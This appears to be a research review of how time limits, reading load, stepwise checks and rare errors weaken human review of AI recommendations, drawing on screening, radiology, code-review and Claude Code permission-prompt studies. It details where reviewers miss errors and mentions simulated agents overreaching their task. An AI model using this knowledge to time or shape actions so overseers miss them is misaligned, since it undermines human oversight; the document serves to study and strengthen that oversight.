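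In the luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues found no sign that participants depended more on an aid when they had less time. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a threat. The shorter limit lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, and the loss was about as large with the aid as without it. When a bag held no threat, participants with the aid stopped searching earlier, but the shorter limit did not significantly increase this effect.

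They suggest the results differ partly because earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people no choice but to follow the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and the aid was only moderately reliable. Participants were right on 88.3% of bags without the aid and 86.3% with it, so ignoring the aid made some sense.

This last reason fits the people with 10 seconds better than those with 5. The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, compared with 2.81 for people with 10 seconds and 1.96 for people with 5, so the 5-second group could have gained by relying on it more. They may not have realised this, because they knew the aid could be wrong but apparently not how often, and because nearly all of its errors were false alarms.

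Task difficulty also seems to matter. Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find and concluded that following the aid under time pressure helps less when the targets are easy to find. This fits the luggage result, since people who can still do the task in time have less reason to rely on the aid.

The findings conflict partly because studies measure reliance on the AI differently. People in a hurry make more mistakes, so they disagree with an accurate system more often and have more chances to switch to its answer. Hua and colleagues suggest this explanation for their finding that people switched answers in 14.8% of trials after a 10-second look and 17.7% after a 2-second look. By a rough estimate from their figures, people switched in about half of their disagreements with the AI at 2 and 5 seconds and in about 46% at 10 seconds. Much of the increase in switching therefore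 came from more frequent disagreement, though people may also have become slightly more willing to switch when they disagreed.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010) found that people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often when time became short, but their strategy did not change significantly. The increased use does not necessarily mean that they checked the automation less.

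Together, the studies suggest that time pressure increases reliance on an aid when it makes people perform much worse than the aid and they are at least partly aware of this. This is a guess about why the results differ, because no experiment described here varied the deadline, the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty together.

### When good accuracy hides missed errors

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of accuracy holding up while people catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes. Participants played doctors treating aliens and used a set of logical rules to choose one of several medicines for each patient. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason. Its recommendation was the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one about 20% of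 the time, and a wrong one otherwise.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each patient. The countdown turned red at zero, but participants could keep working. Some people saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own initial answer, and some never saw it.

| Type of assistance | Time per patient (no timers → timers) | Accuracy (no timers → timers) | Followed a wrong or second-best recommendation (no timers → timers) |
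|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 s → 44 s | 66% → 51% | – |
| Recommendation shown first | 76 s → 41 s | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Recommendation shown after own answer | 79 s → 55 s | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

With timers, people who saw the AI's recommendation first took a little over half as long, and their accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points. But the share of flawed recommendations they rejected fell from 59% to 41%. Asking people for their own answer first limited these declines and added about 14 seconds per patient under time pressure.

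The 41% includes second-best medicines, which earned half marks and did the patient some good, and which a person might choose without copying the AI. It is therefore not quite a catch rate in the sense used for the bank. The half marks also help explain why accuracy fell so little.

The finding also needs replication. In a first experiment with 159 people, everyone alternated between blocks with and without timers. When people saw the recommendations first, the share of flawed ones they followed rose only from 51% without timers to 56% with them, which was not statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with timers stayed quick after the timers were removed. This would have made the timers' effect harder to detect, so they assigned each person to only one condition in the second experiment.

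People differed a lot in how readily they followed the AI, and those who followed it more than most in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Under time pressure, the half of participants who followed the AI more scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw its recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other participants scored about the same in both cases. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a short window does not weaken every reviewer equally.

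With medical images, the effect of time pressure looks smaller. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) analyses 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, half of them made under time pressure. Reliance on the AI averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (full alignment). Participants' confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5.

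*Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not change the rate of automation bias among pathologists but seemed to make it more severe. Pathologists also gave the AI's advice significantly more weight under time pressure, which may explain how both findings can be true. When the answer is a number, giving wrong advice more weight can make the resulting errors larger without making them more frequent. A log that recorded only whether the AI had misled the pathologist would not show this change.

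*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, reports the experiment closest to real approval. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles and had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice. With less time, they were less accurate at deciding when to follow the advice. Showing them more of the reasoning behind the advice did not prevent this, perhaps because an explanation also takes time to read.

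In all of these studies, the AI produced only a label, a number or a choice with a brief reason. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the enforced time limit for people reviewing a current AI agent's commands or a language model's longer drafts.

### Limits on looking and limits on answering

The experiments limit time in different ways. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look at the faces but not how long they could think afterwards. The luggage limit covered both looking and answering. Swaroop and colleagues used a countdown, but nothing happened when it ran out. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* notes that other researchers simply tell participants to be quick, and that every method leads people to trade accuracy for speed.

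The bank's reviewer must look at the payment, weigh the AI's recommendation and press a button before time runs out. Participants in the experiment could think for as long as they liked after the faces vanished, so they had no deadline to panic about or miss. They may therefore have done better than a reviewer would if the whole window were equally short, although the reviewer could still see the case while weighing the advice.

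When reviewers have a time limit, the results also depend on how unanswered cases are counted. In the luggage experiment, a bag counted as safe if the participant didn't answer in time, just as a payment subject to a veto goes through if nobody blocks it in time. The shorter limit raised missed threats by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. Hurried participants became more reluctant to report a threat, and the timeout rule may have contributed. If unanswered bags had counted as threats, the same people might have missed fewer threats and stopped more harmless bags.

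Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone before seeing the AI's recommendation. Giving people less time to reconsider after the recommendation usually reduced their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time for the first answer did not consistently increase it. A likely reason is that people who have already answered can keep that answer when time runs short, whereas people who haven't can only use the AI's.

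The effect of time pressure on people using an automated aid might depend on when they get its advice. Hua and colleagues cite a luggage-screening study in which time pressure harmed the performance of people working alone, but not of people who got an aid's advice after inspecting the bag themselves. When the advice came first, as it usually does in human review, time pressure did as much harm with the aid as without it.

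### How well the predictions hold up

As predicted, people judged less accurately when they had less time in every experiment here that measured unaided performance under different time limits. The square-root rule is less well supported, since it roughly fits the luggage results but clearly fails for faces. An organisation choosing a review window would be safest measuring accuracy at several lengths on its own cases, because results from one task are little help in predicting where accuracy will level off in another.

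People can use a larger share of the available time when the window is shortened, so the assumption that they stop halfway through, based on Murphy and colleagues' dot experiment, needs correcting. Luggage screeners given 10 seconds per bag took an average of 4.8 seconds to answer correctly, just under half the window. When given 5 seconds, they took 3.2, or nearly two-thirds. In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*, people looking for a letter T among Ls also used more of the available time as the pressure increased. Reviewers may therefore make up for part of a cut by leaving less of the window unused.

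The evidence is mixed on whether advice makes people start out closer to "approve". In a master's thesis, *Under Pressure*, Van Rossum (2025) fitted the diffusion model to the choices of 74 people who judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI or a human expert. Advice worked mainly by shifting the starting point, and the lean towards agreeing was stronger under time pressure. If that is right, a short window both strengthens the initial lean towards approval and reduces the evidence that could overcome it.

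When they had enough time, people tended to resist an AI that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure weakened this resistance but did not make them rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the adviser was accurate. The aircraft experiment, which found no head start, had many more trials per person but no tight deadline, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

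Hua and colleagues cite research in which an overall time limit harmed performance more than a strict limit on each trial. This casts doubt on the diffusion model's prediction that reviewers do better with an hourly total than with the same countdown on every case. The overall limit may have done more harm because people budget their time badly or because they feel rushed from the start. Pressure may also build up over a run of cases. In the letter-search experiment, people did two searches in a row, and time pressure lowered accuracy more in the second.

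The models also leave out the effect of earlier review windows on the present one. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with a 95% reliable aid. Those who had learned to follow the aid under time pressure in the first session kept following it in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it. Swaroop and colleagues' participants also kept their hurried habits after the timers were removed. Reviewers who get a longer window after months of rushing may keep approving at the old speed.

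## Which checks can be done in seconds, and which need minutes?

People comparing two photographs of a face learn most of what they will learn within a few seconds. Some specialists get useful information from an image much faster. In the 1970s, Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too short a time to search an image deliberately. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d-prime of 1.

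Later experiments had similar results with other images. In one, 55 radiologists judged mammograms and 38 cytologists, who examine cells for disease, judged images of cervical smears. Each image appeared for a quarter of a second to two seconds, and half were abnormal. D-prime was about 1 for the radiologists and 1.2 for the cytologists. People without training did little better than chance.

The experts could tell that something was wrong but not where. After the image had gone, all of the cytologists and some of the radiologists also had to click where they thought the abnormality was. They were right about 15% of the time, no better than chance, and those who felt surer that an image was abnormal were no better at locating the abnormality.

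A longer look does not seem to improve this first impression much. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* compared radiologists' impressions of mammograms after half a second and with no time limit, and found no dramatic difference. Untrained participants performed at chance in both conditions. If the first impression improves little with time, most of what a radiologist gains after the first second comes from searching the image.

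### Why a glance is a poor check when errors are rare

In the laboratory, where half of the images were abnormal, an expert with a d-prime of 1 and no bias towards either answer would be right 69% of the time when they felt that something was wrong. Suppose a reviewer is equally sensitive to an AI system's mistakes, but the system is wrong in only 5 of every 1,000 cases. The reviewer would catch 3 or 4 of the 5 errors and also reject about 307 correct recommendations, so only about 1% of the rejected recommendations would be wrong.

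The reviewer could reject fewer cases, but would then miss most of the errors. At a false rejection rate of 5%, a reviewer with a d-prime of 1 catches 26% of errors. Radiologists who read mammograms in the normal way have a d-prime of about 2.5 to 3, and at the middle of that range they would catch 87% of errors at the same false rejection rate.

A reviewer who cannot locate the problem also has trouble acting on it. A bank can hardly block a customer's payment because of a reviewer's half-second impression that something is wrong, and a colleague who takes over the case has to start the review again.

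A glance might still help a reviewer decide which cases to review fully. If the reviewer in the example fully reviewed only the cases that felt wrong, they would avoid about 69% of the reading but leave 31% of the errors without a full review.

The choice of cases would also depend heavily on who was looking. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* had 39 radiologists rate each mammogram on two occasions, after viewing it for half a second each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, only 13 radiologists agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to reach 0.6, the minimum standard for reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was only 0.31.

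### What happens when experts hurry through whole cases

A few seconds may be enough to check a chest X-ray for cancer. In one experiment, radiologists did about as well with four seconds as with no time limit, but missed more cancers when they had a second or less. They almost always noticed obvious cancers after a quarter of a second, and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked. The diffusion model predicts this pattern when cases vary in clarity.

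A CT scan contains hundreds of images, so a short time per image can add up to a long review. A radiologist who reports 34 abdominal scans in a seven-hour day has about 12 minutes for each scan, or about a second for each of its roughly 700 images. Many of those images show the same tissue in a different plane or at a different setting, so per-image averages are poor evidence of carelessness, though lawyers have used them that way.

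Halving the time for a whole scan reduces accuracy more clearly. In a pilot trial, five radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed.

With so few radiologists, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Some of the extra misses may also have happened because the radiologists became more cautious about reporting a finding, since fourteen radiologists in another experiment raised fewer false alarms when they had to work faster.

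In records of ordinary work, the link between speed and error is much weaker. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of reports that contained a discrepancy with reports that did not. CT reports with a discrepancy took an average of 25.8 minutes, and those without took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant, though there were only 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays.

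*Computed tomographic colonography* covers nearly 5,000 scans of the bowel. Radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found more polyps, but 16% more time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate.

These records don't contradict the trial. Radiologists who set their own pace spend longer on difficult scans and also make more mistakes on them, so a hurried report on an easy scan can be less likely to contain a mistake than a slow report on a hard one. A study has to impose a shorter review time, as the trial did, to measure its effect.

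### How long reading takes

Many AI recommendations come with a written justification, and reading speed sets a minimum time for checking it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute. Older people and those reading in a second language are slower.

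The shortest window in which a reviewer can read the whole text is therefore

minimum window = non-decision time + number of words / reading speed

Just reading a 500-word justification takes about two minutes. The table also gives speeds for other kinds of reading, taken from an older theory by Ronald Carver that Brysbaert reviews.

| Kind of reading | Words per minute | Time for 500 words |
|---|---|---|
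| Learning the content for a test (Carver) | 200 | 2 min 30 s |
| Normal reading, slow end of the usual range | 175 | 2 min 51 s |
| Normal reading, average | 238 | 2 min 6 s |
| Normal reading, fast end of the usual range | 300 | 1 min 40 s |
| Skimming for ideas (Carver) | 450 | 1 min 7 s |
| Scanning for particular words (Carver) | 650 | 46 s |

Carver's figures are probably too high. He put normal reading at 300 words per minute, and Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate reading speeds other than reading and scanning. An average reader gets through about 40 words in ten seconds, and would read fewer than five in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged per claim.

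Looking for mistakes slows people down further. Brysbaert describes an old American reading test in which students had to find an out-of-place word towards the end of each paragraph. They read 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those speeds, 500 words take between 3 minutes 15 seconds and 3 minutes 51 seconds. The college-level text also contributed to the slow pace, but the test resembles review more closely than reading for pleasure does.

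Reading a justification is also different from checking it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 320 people used a table of facts about a person to judge either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Some also saw its explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

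The explanations did not make people meaningfully more accurate, but they did make people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, although Marusich and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

If an explanation doesn't help the reviewer tell a correct AI decision from an incorrect one, the time spent reading it is non-decision time. A reviewer who has three minutes and must read a 500-word justification of this kind may have less than a minute left to weigh the evidence. A longer justification would make the review look more thorough but leave less time for the check.

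### Checks made of several steps

Many real checks violate three of the central assumptions that *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists for the diffusion model: evidence arrives continuously, the decision has a single stage, and the drift rate and other parameters stay constant during the decision.

Suppose the bank's AI system recommends releasing a payment and explains why in 500 words. The reviewer reads the explanation (126 seconds), finds the invoice it mentions (34 seconds), and compares the bank details on the invoice with those on the payment (20 seconds). The fraudster has copied everything except the account number, so only the comparison can expose the fraud. A reviewer who has to stop after 159 seconds has therefore learned nothing about whether the payment is fraudulent, although another 21 seconds would almost certainly have been enough to find out.

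The table compares this check with a diffusion curve that reaches the same 95% accuracy after three minutes. Right and wrong recommendations are equally common, and a reviewer who runs out of time guesses. In the last column, the total time for the three steps varies across cases with a standard deviation of 45 seconds. All values are invented.

| Review window | Smooth diffusion curve | Steps take a fixed time | Steps vary in length |
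|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 min | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 min | 91% | 50% | 54% |
| 3 min | 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 4 min | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| 5 min | 98% | 95% | 95% |

Cutting the window from four minutes to two lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points on the smooth curve and by 37 points on the stepped curve, where the steps vary in length. Cutting it from two minutes to one lowers accuracy by another 8 points on the smooth curve but only 4 on the stepped one, because accuracy there is already low. A manager who tested only one-minute and two-minute windows would find hardly any difference and might conclude that time doesn't matter for this check. Accuracy that stays flat as the window grows can therefore mean either that reviewers have reached their ceiling or that every window tested was too short.

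A reviewer who runs out of time is more likely to approve than to guess, because most recommendations are right. That reviewer would catch no errors until there was enough time to make the comparison, yet the approval log would look no different.

Air traffic controllers seem to check for conflicts in steps. *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* (Eisma, Looijestijn and de Winter, 2020) describes a model by Pompanon and Raufaste, who tracked the eyes of 30 experienced controllers as they looked for conflicts between pairs of aircraft. In this model, controllers first check whether the aircraft are converging, then compare their altitudes, and only then study the geometry of the two paths. After the first step, a controller can dismiss a pair that is flying apart, but a pair converging at the same altitude needs all three. The average time per pair doesn't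 show this difference, and a deadline based on it would mostly cut short the checks on pairs that might conflict.

The decisive step does not always come last. If an error is equally likely to be anywhere in a case and the reviewer works through it at a steady pace, the catch rate rises in a straight line:

catch rate = share of the case examined × chance of recognising an error on reaching it

A reviewer who recognises 90% of errors and gets through a third of the case will catch 30% of them.

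Diagnostic Imaging reports an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists searched CT scans of lungs for small growths called nodules. On average, they searched 26.7% of the lung tissue in 3 minutes and 16 seconds. Of 992 correct detections, 990 were close to a point where the radiologist had looked, so radiologists almost never found nodules they had not looked near. They also missed nodules they had looked near. One radiologist recognised only 47 of the 100 nodules they looked near, while another recognised 103 of 124. Individual radiologists found between 47 and 114 of the 157 nodules.

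These experts did better than the straight line predicts, though. They searched about a quarter of the tissue, but their gaze passed near at least 55% of the nodules. Their eyes evidently went to suspicious places more often than chance, as one would expect if the first impression guides the search.

### How slow a decision can the diffusion model describe?

Researchers have usually reserved the diffusion model for tasks that take people less than about 1.5 seconds on average. Lerche and Voss (2017), in *Experimental validation of the diffusion model*, questioned this limit and validated the model on decisions that took several seconds. Others have fitted a version of it to chess problems and spelling tests. Boag and colleagues likewise concluded that models of this kind can describe decisions averaging 2 to 10 seconds.

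None of this work covers a three-minute review of a document. How well the model fits a check probably depends more on the number of steps than on the number of seconds. It may fit well when a reviewer spends eight seconds weighing details on one screen, but not at all when the reviewer spends that time looking up two records. The model's accuracy figures for windows of a minute or more should therefore apply only to checks where evidence keeps arriving throughout.

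Response times alone may not show which kind of check a reviewer is doing. Eisma and colleagues tracked judgements more directly by having participants watch 20-second clips of two moving dots and hold down the space bar for as long as they thought the dots would collide. This recorded their judgement at every moment. If reviewers gave a running answer in the same way, a stepped check would show up as a sudden change in that answer.

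### Dropping cues under time pressure

The accuracy calculations for shorter windows so far hold the drift rate constant, but people short of time also change what they look at. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied people classifying objects from several features under different amounts of time pressure. Under pressure, they moved from weighing all the available information towards simpler rules that used fewer features.

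The drift rate depends on the evidence the reviewer looks at, so dropping a feature can change it. Suppose that 0.3 of the payment reviewer's drift rate of 0.5 comes from the payee's history and 0.2 from the amount. Halving the window from 10 seconds to 5 lowers accuracy from 93% to 84% if the reviewer still uses both. If the reviewer also stops looking at the payee's history, the drift rate falls to 0.2 and accuracy to 66%. The reviewer would then need 25 seconds of evidence time to reach 84%, compared with 4 seconds when using both features.

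Chen and colleagues found that the simpler rules, which used fewer features, classified objects better than strategies that used every feature. Weak features take time to inspect and can mislead, so a reviewer who skips them may gather evidence faster.

Whether this works for checking an AI system depends on which features the reviewer keeps. A hurried reviewer will probably keep the most obvious ones, such as the amount and the country. The AI system has probably used those too, so the frauds it recommends releasing will tend to look normal on those features. For such a fraud, the drift rate could be zero or point towards approval, even though the same simple rule works well on ordinary payments. As in the face-matching experiment, this problem would not show up in the accuracy across all cases.

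### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies face both limits, because there is a lot to read and the decisive step often comes late. Developers normally submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. Suppose an AI agent deletes a line that checks for an empty value, and code in another file relies on that check. The deletion may look like sensible tidying to a reviewer who reads only the changed lines, however carefully. To see the problem, the reviewer has to open the other file.

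*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly met the target after ten months. Total pull request volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

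| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Nearly all of the fall in human review came from reviews with a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but if careful readings had kept up with the volume, the number of comments would probably have grown too.

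Pull requests were also getting longer. Each reviewer had twice as many, and each was about 1.7 times as long, so reviewers had roughly 3.5 times as many lines to read. To read them all in the same amount of time, they would have had to read roughly 3.5 times as fast. At a hypothetical rate of 300 lines an hour, the median pull request would have gone from 7 minutes of reading to 12.

He et al. measured the time from the first human review to the merge, which was about 20% longer for AI-written pull requests than for comparable others. This time is part of the decision latency, but most of it may be waiting. They did not measure how long anyone spent reading.

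Reviews have also become thinner outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. For pull requests without traceable AI use, the share that got a human review stayed at about 80%. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level on those pull requests, and to 36% on pull requests that used AI. An organisation that tracked only the share of changes with a review would have missed this decline. Some of the decline could be harmless, since cleaner code needs fewer comments.

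In open-source projects, many AI-assisted changes seem to get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project members closed most of the pull requests that people wrote with AI help without explicitly reviewing them. Contributors with little ownership of the code, who presumably know it least, got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### What a flat revert rate shows

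At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) fell slightly over the period. Within two weeks of merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. Neither result suggests that more bad code was getting through, which one might expect if reviewers were checking less.

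This is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It says much less about review, because the number of errors that get through depends on the author as well as the reviewer:

errors merged = errors submitted × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch half of them, so 20 get through. If better AI tools cut the errors to 25 but reviewers catch only 20% of them, 20 still get through. The revert rate would stay the same even though reviewers were catching 5 errors instead of 20. Automated reviewers could hide a fall in human catch rates in the same way.

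Revert counts also include only errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead, and a security hole may stay hidden for years. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times as AI use grew, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. They also warn that the growing volume of changes dilutes the share that are reverted, that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written, and that reverts miss incidents and code that has become harder to maintain.

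Many developers now use AI to shorten the reading. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention. The results do not support the idea that this solves the problem of volume, but it could turn some slow checks into quick ones. An AI tool that points a reviewer to the file that relied on the deleted line lets them confirm the fault in seconds. If the tool misses that file, the reviewer is no more likely to find the fault than without it, and may stop looking sooner.

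## Why do reviewers miss errors when no deadline is imposed?

Claude Code sets no time limit on permission requests, so a deadline cannot explain why 86% of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. Some may have approved it without reading it, and others may have read it without seeing the danger, but Anthropic did not report how long they looked at it.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

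Anthropic told the testers that it was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. The dangerous command appeared only in the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage. Testers rejected the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

The earlier estimate that an approval lowered the odds of danger by only 11% assumed that testers approved harmless commands as often as ordinary users approve permission prompts, 97% of the time. On the same assumption, approvals late in a session said even less:

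| When the dangerous command appeared | Testers who rejected it | How much an approval lowered the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | about 17% | 14% |
| All sessions | 13.6% | 11% |
| After 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 2% |

The last column combines figures from paid testers and ordinary users, but the conclusion hardly depends on the borrowed 97%. Even if the testers had approved every harmless command, an approval would have lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by only 13.6% overall and 5% late in a session.

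The drop from 17% to 5% does not prove that testers became worse at recognising danger, because they may have become readier to approve all commands. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands throughout, their d-prime, which measures how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones, fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. But if their rejection rate for harmless commands fell from 3% to 0.5% late in a session, their d-prime stayed at about 0.9. The 17% and 5% also come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show that command, and people who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

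The test was artificial and Anthropic had an interest in the result, so evidence from developers' own work is a useful check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without close review. This share did not differ reliably between developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%), so general carelessness is a poor explanation for these approvals.

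Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review more carefully either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve actions more freely. All of these figures are self-reported.

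Many users give up the chance to review actions before they run. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or reject each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants rejected 59.6% of those and only 5.9% of the actions that the task required, so the odds of overreach were less than half as high among approved actions as among all 18. Participants averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

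Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any money or recipient involved, and 39% of the actions were overreach. Both probably helped participants notice overreach. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate, because a participant could notice that nobody had asked for $12 travel insurance and still want it.

### Time available and time used

A reviewer who can stop early may gather evidence for less time than the deadline formula assumes:

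time used = the smaller of (review window − non-decision time) and (the time at which the reviewer chooses to stop)

The table applies this to the payment reviewer, assuming a drift rate of 0.5, equally clear cases and 1 second of non-decision time. It also includes a reviewer who always stops after gathering evidence for 2 seconds, and one who cannot judge the cases and whose drift rate is therefore zero.

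| Review window | Uses the whole window | Stops after 2 s of evidence | Cannot judge the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| 3 s | 76% | 76% | 50% |
| 10 s | 93% | 76% | 50% |
| 60 s | over 99.9% | 76% | 50% |

Giving reviewers more time prevents only the errors that a lack of time caused. It doesn't help a reviewer who stops checking after three seconds.

Reviewers also usually have other demands on their time, even when no deadline is imposed. A permission prompt, for example, interrupts a programmer who wants to finish something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners' scrutiny of agents depended on trust, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and time pressure.

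### Rare errors

People stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when they are rare.

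Radiologists who screen for breast cancer see three or four cancers in every 1,000 women. They have no fixed deadline per image, and each image stays up until the expert chooses to move on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than when reading the set.

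A leading explanation is that people use two thresholds when they search. The *identification threshold* is how much evidence they need before calling something a target, as in the diffusion model. The *quitting threshold* determines how long they search before answering that there is no target. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

Suppose a fraud is visible in only one of ten fields on the bank reviewer's screen. The reviewer reads one field per second in random order and recognises 90% of frauds when they reach the right field. A reviewer who reads every field catches 90% of frauds, but one who stops after four fields catches 36%. If the reviewer who stops early also demands stronger evidence, and so recognises only 70% of the frauds they reach, the catch rate falls to 28%. Allowing a minute instead of ten seconds would not raise this rate, because the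 reviewer stops after four seconds.

Quitting a search early causes fewer misses than it would if people searched at random. In the model that *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes, people first inspect the items that look most like a target. Even so, *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists' eyes never settle on the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss.

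Reviewers may learn how long to search from the errors they do find. *How did I miss that?* describes searches that mixed easy and hard targets, in which people missed a relatively high proportion of the hard ones. They seemed to base the length of the whole search on how long it took to find the easy targets. A code reviewer who finds most faults within ten seconds might similarly learn to stop after about ten seconds, and miss a fault that is only visible after checking a second file.

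*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "no target" (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Neither expertise nor time limits made a reliable difference, but the evidence on time limits is weaker than it seems because experiments with tight limits often use simpler displays.

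Miss rates in these experiments commonly rise from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. Whether that is too many depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For example, a searcher with a d-prime of 2.5 misses 11% of targets when half of the cases contain one. If only 2% of cases contain a target, the rule that makes the fewest errors overall would miss 62%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule at that same rate would miss 27%. People therefore report targets more readily than the most accurate rule would, but not readily enough when misses are much worse than false alarms.

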